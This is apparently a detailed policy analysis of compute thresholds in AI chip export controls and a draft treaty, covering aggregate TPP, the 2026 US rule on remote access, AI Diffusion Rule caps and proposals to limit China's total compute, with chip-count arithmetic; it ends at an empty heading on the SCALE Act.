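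The following table compares the four definitions. The last column assumes a cluster exactly at the threshold, running 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed.

| Definition | Threshold in H100s | Network | Location | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer, 2022 | 1,493 | No minimum speed | 41,600 cubic feet | 2.1 years |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 50,500 | Over 100 Gbit/s | One data centre | 23 days |
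| BIS proposal, 2024 | 50,500 | Over 300 Gbit/s | No stated limit | 23 days |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 | Over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work at any speed | Same place, or either network test | 200 years |

The treaty's threshold is so low because it is derived from a limit on training compute. Such limits, like the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, apply to the total computation used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Solving the formula for training FLOP for the number of chips then gives the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster.

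Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small experiments therefore stay possible on unregistered hardware, while a banned run becomes impractically slow. The same calculation with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP gives 1,600 chips, close to the US supercomputer threshold. Most of the difference between the treaty and the American rules therefore comes from how much training each would allow, and for how long, rather than from a disagreement about hardware.

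The case for the threshold of 16 therefore depends on the case for the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have banned training it. Scher and colleagues defend the margin by arguing that nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. A reader who thinks models of DeepSeek-V3's size have proved safe enough could accept the rest of the argument and still set the threshold several times higher.

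The authors also had two practical reasons for the number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would cross the threshold by accident, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than an internet connection outside a data centre. But small clusters are hard to find. The authors think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that a threshold of 16 would be challenging to enforce, but say it might have to be lowered to eight.

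### Memory as a second trigger

A cluster also counts under the treaty if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. That is 16 times the H100's 80 gigabytes. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes the memory criterion as a later addition, meant to close a loophole that allowed training to be distributed across clusters the original definition left out.

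Adding the memory limit changes nothing for H100s, because they reach both limits at the same number of chips. It matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. It would take 107 of Nvidia's H20s to exceed the TPP limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit, since each holds 96 gigabytes. The memory limit thus corrects some of the distortion in aggregate TPP.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a system for halting large training runs. They consider memory speed and interconnect bandwidth as possible measures, but conclude that both are too complex and variable to be the main trigger, for which they prefer FLOP or FLOP/s. They find both useful for secondary checks.

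Their objection is persuasive for bandwidth, as the unanswered questions about the 300 Gbit/s figure show. It is weaker for memory capacity, because data sheets list a fixed number of gigabytes and calculating the total takes one multiplication. However, a memory limit widens the rule's scope, which is already very broad when the limit is low.

### What a low threshold would cost

Registration under the treaty is much more demanding than the quarterly email BIS proposed. Within 120 days, each government would have to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, even within one country, it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from an international technical body.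 Broken chips would stay on the register until that body certified their destruction.

The workload depends on how owners have divided up their chips. A country with a million H100-equivalents would have ten entries on its register if the chips all sat in data centres of 100,000, but almost 42,000 entries if they sat in groups of 24. If each of those small owners spent 33 hours a year on paperwork, a tenth of the time that BIS expected of a large company, the paperwork alone would take about 1.4 million hours a year. This example is invented, since real countries have a mixture of sizes, but it shows why moving the threshold from 50,000 chips to 16 changes the kind of administration required.

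Paperwork would probably cost less than moving hardware and inspecting it. Large data centres could keep their chips and stay privately owned, but a university department or small company with three or four servers might have to move them to a monitored facility at its own expense and use them remotely. The facility might have to add space first. Governments would also have to staff the inspections. The US experience is discouraging, since inspectors in the late 1990s did not visit most of the supercomputers the country had exported.

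Scher and colleagues discuss a staggered version in which governments declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would match the work to the number of inspectors available, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips, so the draft has a single deadline.

### Changing the number later

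Faster hardware makes cluster thresholds outdated, as it did the MTOPS limits of the 1990s. Training methods also improve, so the same capacity produces a better model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold equivalent to 16 H100s today would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. No register could track hardware at that scale, so the treaty also restricts research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, a cluster threshold is useful for only a limited time, unless the government that sets it is willing to allow more capable models each year.

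The definitions differ in who may change them. The supercomputer figures are part of the export regulations, so BIS has to amend the regulations to change them. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts that would adjust a threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. This would base the threshold on evidence, although they want a substantial safety margin because tests of AI capabilities are still imprecise.

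The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the cluster-size threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The Council's founding members, the United States and China, can each veto it.

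## Adding up chip ratings across a data centre

Aggregate TPP became a legal threshold on November 19, 2026, when the US rule on remote access took effect. Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send covered chips to an overseas data centre that supplies an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies from China and certain other countries. The cluster definitions of 2022 to 2025 covered machines that could work together on one task, but this rule covers rented capacity, and the total can include chips that each serve a different user.

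The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The government issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Agencies often reserve that procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

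### Renting before the rule

Export law developed around objects that cross borders. Shipping a chip to China is an export, but for years BIS held that letting a Chinese company use a chip in another country over the internet was not. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It also held that letting foreigners use software remotely on a US server was not an export, provided that they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

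The opinion mattered little while the controls were about missiles and single supercomputers, but it became very important once AI developers could rent thousands of chips by the hour. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. Guidance issued on May 31, 2026 confirmed that this includes foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy one H100, but it could rent 10,000 from a local operator without a licence.

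BIS had started to restrict such rentals in January 2026, but only for chips going to China under its new licensing policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) required buyers there to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule doesn't fully withdraw the 2009 opinion, but Wiley concludes that it materially narrows it. This is because the licence requirement applies to the hardware, when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and the rental contract is the end use that triggers the requirement. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, described the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is close to the practical effect but legally inaccurate. The difference leaves a large gap, because the control does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point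 out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Applying the rule to one order

Suppose a company in Japan orders 1,000 H200s from an American server maker. It plans to rent 800 to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company and 200 to Japanese universities.

The rule covers the hardware because each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, far above the 4,800 at which a chip falls under entry 3A090. It also covers computers that contain such chips (entry 4A090), equipment classified elsewhere on the control list that meets the same thresholds, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products that contain the chips are covered too. US export rules usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that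 this exemption does not apply here.

The customer, the Tokyo subsidiary, counts because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It would also count if the parent were headquartered in Macau or any other country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Johnson described the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but such restrictions would have missed the rentals that the government was worried about.

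The control also covers indirect access, so the Japanese company could not avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will pass the capacity on. But because the test is based on headquarters, it does not cover a start-up that Chinese founders run from Singapore and that has no Chinese parent company. BIS still expects suppliers to look into Chinese ownership and control when they check their customers.

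The third step is to add up the ratings of the 800 H200s, which come to 12.7 million aggregate TPP, so a licence is needed. The universities' 200 chips do not count, because the threshold applies only to what the data centre supplies to the listed companies. With 700 chips the total would be 11.1 million, and this control would not require a licence. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators to consider separating the capacity that serves listed companies from the rest.

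It is unclear whether an operator with several Chinese tenants must add their compute together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to significant volumes of compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, whereas the preamble describes access for "an entity". If the total covers all of these tenants, ten with 100 H200s each put the operator over the threshold. Ten tenants with 700 each do not if each is counted separately. The first reading fits a rule about data centres better and is safer for an operator to assume.

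Finally, the exporter must have "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, this includes awareness of a high probability of that use, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out is treated as knowing. Still, the server maker has an order for 1,000 H200s, not the Japanese company's rental contracts. It can find the chip's TPP on a data sheet, but the figure that decides whether it needs a licence depends on what its customer has promised to other people.

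BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of refusal it applies to parts for Chinese supercomputers.

### Linked data centres

An operator could easily avoid a limit per building by putting 700 H100s in each of two buildings, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them pool resources, even out workloads and copy data, so that they work as "a unified whole".

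This definition depends on what the network is used for, not on a minimum speed like the one in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, so it avoids the question of whether a speed applies to each cable or each server. It also covers sites that could never train a model together. Cloud companies routinely copy data between distant cities and move customers' work to whichever site has room, over connections much too slow for the constant exchange of results that training needs. Two such sites with 500 H100s each, all rented to Chinese companies, would have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million and exceed the threshold.

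The definition joins the three activities with "and", so a literal reading requires all three. An operator that balances workloads between two sites but keeps their data separate could also claim that the sites are not linked, though BIS might not accept this.

The larger gap is that TPP is added up across the chips in a data centre and any linked to it, rather than across all the chips one customer rents. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 7,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of 111 million, without any operator crossing the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across ten separate sites, but it could run models for its users or carry out hundreds of smaller experiments.

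The sum also leaves out duration, because TPP is a rate. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for a week is far over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it but gets about seven times as much computation.

### Later changes, recommenders and the 90 days

The threshold continues to apply after delivery. If the Japanese company had first rented all its chips to universities and signed the Chinese customer two years later, the new use would need a licence, even though no chip had moved. The duty falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer, and according to Morrison Foerster, it does not matter whether they took part in the original sale. Operators therefore have to keep a running total. An operator already supplying 600 H100s to Chinese tenants can add at most 157 more without exceeding the threshold.

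Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media company plays next, and BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the capacity must serve only recommender systems and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements.

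The exemption could be large, because big Chinese internet companies need a lot of computing for recommendations. Aggregate TPP is also least helpful for this part of the rule, because a thousand H100s have the same rating whether they rank videos or train a language model. A customer can switch them between the two by loading different software, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to keep track of what its customer is running.

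Data centres that already supplied these companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that has to replace its chips every few years, but it affects future purchases and would not shut down chips already installed. Under a separate clause, qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21, 2026 to arrive.

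Morrison Foerster also objects to BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, calling them contestable. That status matters to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed contracts for such deployments.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

The number of chips that fit under the threshold varies almost fourfold between Nvidia's recent models. The H100 and the H200 have the same rated speed, so a data centre using either one crosses the threshold at its 758th chip. The newer GB200 and GB300 come in racks of 72 chips, and Nvidia's data sheets give their speeds for a whole rack.

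Nvidia advertises 1,440 petaflops for the GB200 rack in FP4, its 4-bit format. That figure assumes sparsity, which TPP excludes. The dense rate is 720 petaflops, or 10 per chip. Ten petaflops are 10,000 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 10,000 by the bit length of 4 gives each chip a TPP of 40,000. The GB300 rack reaches 1,080 dense petaflops in FP4, or 15 per chip, which gives a TPP of 60,000. So 300 GB200s or 200 GB300s add up to exactly 12,000,000, and one more chip takes the total above that.

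Operators usually rent these machines out by the rack, which lowers the effective limits. Four GB200 racks have an aggregate TPP of 11.5 million and stay below the threshold, but a fifth brings the total to 14.4 million. Three GB300 racks total 13 million, so an operator can supply at most two without a licence. The B200 and B300, the versions of these chips for ordinary eight-chip servers, are about 10% slower, and their limits are 333 and 222 chips.

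This threshold is low compared with earlier proposals. Counted in H100s, it is about half the 2022 supercomputer threshold and, on the 8-bit reading, 1/67 of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower one.

The level has to be judged against the purpose that the Bureau of Industry and Security gives for it. The rule is meant to keep the listed companies from computing power sufficient to train or run advanced AI models that could support weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks. (The text calls them "Super Intelligence" or "SI" models, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.)

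At half their 8-bit peak, 758 H100s would need 4.2 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody will train a frontier model on a cluster just under the threshold. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 is feasible, however. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 hours for it, and the H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips. The same work would take 757 of these chips about five months. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and a few hundred H100s can serve many users. A limit of 12,000,000 therefore looks too low if it is aimed only at frontier training, but high enough to allow much of what BIS says it wants to prevent.

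### The credit for 4-bit speed

Multiplying speed by bit length makes number formats comparable only if a chip's speed exactly doubles each time the bit length halves. The GB200 meets this condition, with a TPP of 40,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. For the GB300, Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed by half over the GB200 and left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged, so its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. The regulation uses the highest value, which for the GB300 is 60,000.

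Three fleets at the threshold show the effect. Speeds are dense peaks in petaflops, from Nvidia's data sheets.

| | 758 H100s | 300 GB200s | 200 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Aggregate TPP | 12.0 million | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| 16-bit speed | 750 | 750 | 500 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit speed | no 4-bit format | 3,000 | 3,000 |

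Developers do much of their training in 8-bit and 16-bit formats because rounding to 4 bits can make training unstable. The GB300 fleet is a third slower than the other two for that work, although all three count the same under the law. A job that takes 60 days on 300 GB200s takes 90 days on 200 GB300s at the same utilization. The gap is wider in whole racks, since two GB300 racks have half the 8-bit speed of four GB200 racks.

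The comparison changes for running models. Many operators store a finished model in 4-bit numbers, and a 4-bit operation then does the same job as an 8-bit one, but TPP counts it as only half as much. Both newer fleets can do 3,000 petaflops of this work, against 1,500 for the H100s, which have to use their 8-bit circuits. The bit-length factor therefore understates the newer chips' performance at running models, although the highest-value rule overstates the GB300's for another purpose. The 758 H100s can also read about 2,500 terabytes per second from memory, compared with only 1,600 for the 200 GB300s, which reduces the newer chips' advantage when they generate text.

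The error in training is on the cautious side, because it leads BIS to require a licence for GB300s sooner than their 8-bit speed would justify. Letting a fast training chip through would be more worrying. BIS could remove the discrepancy by rating every chip at 8 bits, but a fixed format goes out of date, as Adjusted Peak Performance did with its 64-bit arithmetic. If developers move most of their training to 4-bit numbers, the GB300's higher rating will be accurate.

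### How companies and governments responded

Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before the rule came out. A week earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Such a quota limits the Chinese share of an operator's business but not the total amount. If Nvidia measures the quota in chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could comply while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence. After the rule appeared, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

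Some operators seem to be selling their chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that a reseller, GPU Mart, attributed a surge of B300s on the market to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen claimed to sell to Russians and Iranians as well. Resellers have an interest in exaggerating supply, so these claims are weak evidence of how many chips are being resold. But they point to a real risk of controlling rentals. A chip in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant is at least in a known place, but it may be impossible to trace after it is resold.

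SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives the most detailed account of the commercial effects. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia has had its manufacturing partners stop AI server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly telling customers in the region that even existing orders will not ship, and lenders have paused financing for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

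These figures do not measure the effect of the 12,000,000 threshold. The rule's separate licence requirement for five more countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, applies whatever the amount. Only companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, and their shipments are subject to reporting duties. One would expect that requirement alone to halt deliveries to Southeast Asia. Delayed business may also resume once BIS grants licences.

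Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China itself. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s, or 1,400 times the threshold. Part of their public evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times more than the value Taiwan records exporting to China. They acknowledge that much of that gap could have an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them.

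Their better evidence is the price of servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 each. That is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. Price alone cannot prove that a particular server was illegal to ship, but it makes large-scale diversion likely. They estimate the suspect trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If that is even roughly right, a limit on rentals covers only one of China's two main sources of American computing power. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training at home and running their models overseas.

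The Chinese government objected at once. EconoTimes reported that its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures and that a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised to "do what is necessary" to protect the country's rights. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years.

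The law firm Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as issues on which industry should consider submitting comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027. Existing operators face their own deadline only four weeks later, so they will have to work out their totals in the meantime.

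## Caps on the total compute of a buyer or a country

A limit on one data centre does not stop a company from filling a second one, or a country from building up computing power over several years. Since January 2025, US officials and members of Congress have drafted several limits on a company's or country's total computing power. These differ in which chips they count and in whether they compare the total with a fixed number, American sales of the same chip, or all the AI hardware in the United States.

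### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for chips under paragraph .a of entry 3A090, which covers the more powerful of the list's two groups of chips. BIS published the rule on January 15, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

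The rule sorted the world into three groups. Buyers from 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips without a licence or a national limit. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Everyone else, including buyers in India, Israel and Brazil, faced limits on quantity, which BIS stated in aggregate TPP.

Under the smallest limit, a company outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,699 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. This allowance applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance, and send BIS a copy within 30 days.

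That statement did not account for the size of the new order. In the text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the buyer certifies only that it has not yet received 26,900,000 TPP that year. In the preamble, BIS also called for a promise that the new order would not take the buyer over the limit, but the statement omitted it. A company that had already received 20,000,000 TPP could therefore truthfully sign the statement and order another 20,000,000, which would break the rule even though the seller's paperwork looked correct.

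Larger purchases needed a licence, and BIS capped the total compute it would license for each country. It would presume approval until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 totalled 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, and then refuse further applications through 2027. A country could get up to twice as much if its government promised to protect the chips.

Companies could avoid the country ceiling by becoming "validated end users", which required meeting many security and reporting conditions. One of the two kinds of approval BIS offered, the national approval, was available to companies from outside the allied group. It was valid in one country and gave the company its own allocation, which grew each quarter. The next table converts these limits into numbers of chips.

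| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 448 |
| One country's licensed purchases, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| One nationally approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 | 71,200 |
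| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 84,400 |

The second kind of approval was for cloud companies from the United States and the allied places. It was valid almost worldwide and set limits as percentages instead of amounts. A company could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, with at most 7% in any one country there. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The total was the aggregate TPP of the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

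A US company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 500,000 of them abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could go outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as Malaysia. Because the limits were shares of a company's total, they favoured companies that were already large. A company with 20,000 H100s could put only 1,400 in Malaysia.

The percentages roughly matched where the industry had already built. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites SemiAnalysis data that put over half of AI data-centre capacity in the United States and over three-quarters in the United States and the allied places combined. But individual companies could still be over the limits. CSIS expected Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, to exceed the 7% limit.

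### What the country ceiling left out

The ceiling of 790 million TPP covered only licensed purchases by companies without approved status, so it did not limit a country's total compute. It excluded purchases under the yearly allowance and chips delivered before 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that it also excluded chips going to approved companies.

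These exclusions could easily let in more chips than the ceiling allows. Ten unrelated companies that each used their full yearly allowance for three years would together import 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's entire licensed allocation. Two nationally approved companies could own another 640,000 by 2027.

BIS based the company allocations on the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models, and set them about 12 months behind what it expected the leading developers to need. The allocations rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The country ceiling stayed flat, although advances in hardware and training affected it too.

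CSIS illustrates the effect by converting the ceiling into newer chips. The ceiling equals about 13,200 GB300s or, if hardware performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. A fixed ceiling loses value because developers elsewhere keep building larger clusters, not because the chip count falls, since each newer chip does more.

Malaysia shows how tight the cap could be. CSIS, again using SemiAnalysis data, puts Malaysia's data-centre capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and a projected 3,500 megawatts by 2027, with almost half of the 2027 capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 49,900 H100s would use about 70 megawatts, or about 4% of the capacity designed for those chips. Approved companies would have had to fill nearly all the rest.

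### Who would know when a country was full

Before BIS published the rule, critics who had seen a draft argued that sellers could not comply with a country cap. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in *Export Controls on AI Chips* that it would be nearly impossible for a company to know whether its next shipment would take a country over the limit, because the company would have to know about every competitor's sales. In ITIF's example, three American companies each apply to ship 10,000 chips to a country with a cap of 25,000. ITIF asked how the government would choose between them, and whether a signed contract for 25,000 chips would shut out other sellers before anyone delivered a chip.

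Licensing meant that only BIS had to keep the total, because every export above the small-buyer allowance needed a licence. Applicants had to state the aggregate TPP of their shipment, file separately for each country and attach a purchase order. BIS would generally issue one-year licences for no more than the quantity on the order, and would publish each country's running total on an online dashboard. A seller could check the dashboard before negotiating and would get a definite answer when BIS decided on the licence.

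ITIF's question about the three sellers is harder to answer because the paragraph of the rule that sets the ceiling gives no method for choosing among applications that together exceed it. Deciding them in order of arrival would favour early applicants, and the purchase-order requirement would only partly discourage speculative applications, because an order could be conditional on the licence.

Tracking licences would also have produced an inaccurate total. BIS called its figure an "installed base", but planned to add up the chips it had licensed, including any the customer later decided not to buy. Broken, lost, resold or relocated chips were supposed to be subtracted, but BIS would have needed someone to report them. The total would have left out chips from Chinese manufacturers, since nobody would have applied to BIS for a licence to sell them.

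ITIF had already written that a cap could work if the government reviewed and added up all sales, but it objected that this would be burdensome. That objection still stands, although such a review would answer ITIF's other objection, about knowing the totals. According to ITIF, BIS's licensing for a handful of countries was already slow and unpredictable, and the rule would have extended it to most of the world. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody found out how long the licences would have taken or how far the totals would have drifted from the real stock of chips.

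### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China uses a relative limit. It combines its ceilings on each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth with a cap on volume. For each product, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to supply evidence that:

aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × aggregate TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

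The American side of the formula covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. Both sides refer to the same product, so the TPP per chip cancels out, and the rule allows one chip for China for every two that the maker has shipped to American users.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to users in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have licensed to unapproved buyers in India over three years. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

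The formula discourages companies from designing a chip only for China. BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and a version with different figures counts as a different product. A version that nobody buys in the United States would have an allowance of zero. The formula also slows exports of ageing chips, because the allowance stops growing once American customers switch to a newer model.

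However, the cap applies to each product separately and does not limit China's total compute. Sales of AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names as eligible, don't reduce the number of H200s that Nvidia may send. The calculation also leaves out Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The formula therefore only partly serves BIS's goal of keeping China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

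Proving compliance may also be difficult for some applicants. The formula counts only chips for use in the United States. A chip maker knows how many chips it shipped to American server companies, but some of the servers built with them go abroad. A distributor that applies for a licence may not know how many chips of the same model other exporters have already sent to China. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications and that it expected only about 100 additional applications a year, few enough to examine individually.

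### The draft of March 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations long after the government stopped applying it. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded it. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office decided that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule covered by the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), the same month it adopted the threshold for remote access.

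In the meantime BIS had drafted another global rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", which reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The draft set tiers at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It exempted small buyers if they ran software that stopped anyone from linking their chips into a larger cluster.

These tiers were much more generous than the 2025 limits. A thousand GB300s have an aggregate TPP of 60 million, over twice the old yearly allowance for one buyer. The top tier began at 200,000 chips, or 12 billion TPP, which is 15 times the old ceiling for a country.

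Tiers stated in GB300s are easy to understand, but the government would need a way to convert other chips to GB300s. By TPP, 1,000 GB300s equal 3,790 H100s. By 8-bit speed they equal about 2,500, and by memory bandwidth about 2,400. A buyer with 3,000 H100s would therefore be in the lowest tier by TPP but above it by 8-bit speed or memory bandwidth.

The software condition addressed a weakness of all limits per buyer, which is that buyers can pool their chips. Ten companies that each buy 900 chips stay below a threshold of 1,000, yet together they have enough for a cluster of 9,000. Software that stops the chips from working together would prevent such a cluster, so the exemption would have depended on whether a determined owner could remove the software.

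The White House office that reviews regulations announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn the draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Its author did not know why but expected BIS to submit a revised version, because the AI Action Plan was an important part of the administration's agenda.

### Moolenaar's 10%

In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar proposed comparing China's total compute with that of the United States, which none of these rules does. He made the proposal in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and argued that earlier controls had paid too much attention to types of chips and too little to total compute.

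The letter combined two limits. American companies could sell China chips only slightly better than the best that China produced at commercial scale, and China's aggregate compute should stay at or below 10% of the American total. Moolenaar defined China's aggregate as its own production plus the chips sold to it. The room left for exports is therefore:

10% of the US total − China's own production − chips already sold to China

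The United States directly controls only the last of these three terms. If Chinese factories alone took the country past 10%, China's share would still rise even if BIS refused every licence. China's ceiling also rises with American investment, doubling if the US total doubles. This suits the aim of preserving a lead, but not of keeping a dangerous capability out of reach.

Moolenaar thought a 10% cap would leave plenty of room for American chips. The letter repeats the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and states that US companies were deploying around 14 million. If those 14 million were all in the United States and every chip counted equally, the cap would be 1.4 million, leaving room for 1.2 million American chips that year. The 14 million figure is doubtful because the letter attributes it to a CSIS study of the AI Diffusion Rule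 but dates the study to July 2024, six months before the rule came out. Counting chips also treats a Huawei chip and a much faster Nvidia chip as equal.

The definition left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent or own abroad. Moolenaar wanted to allow rentals from US cloud companies up to the same technical level as sales, because these companies could check their customers and log each job. But under this definition, a Chinese developer could have used a million rented chips in Malaysia without adding to China's total.

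### The SCALE Act

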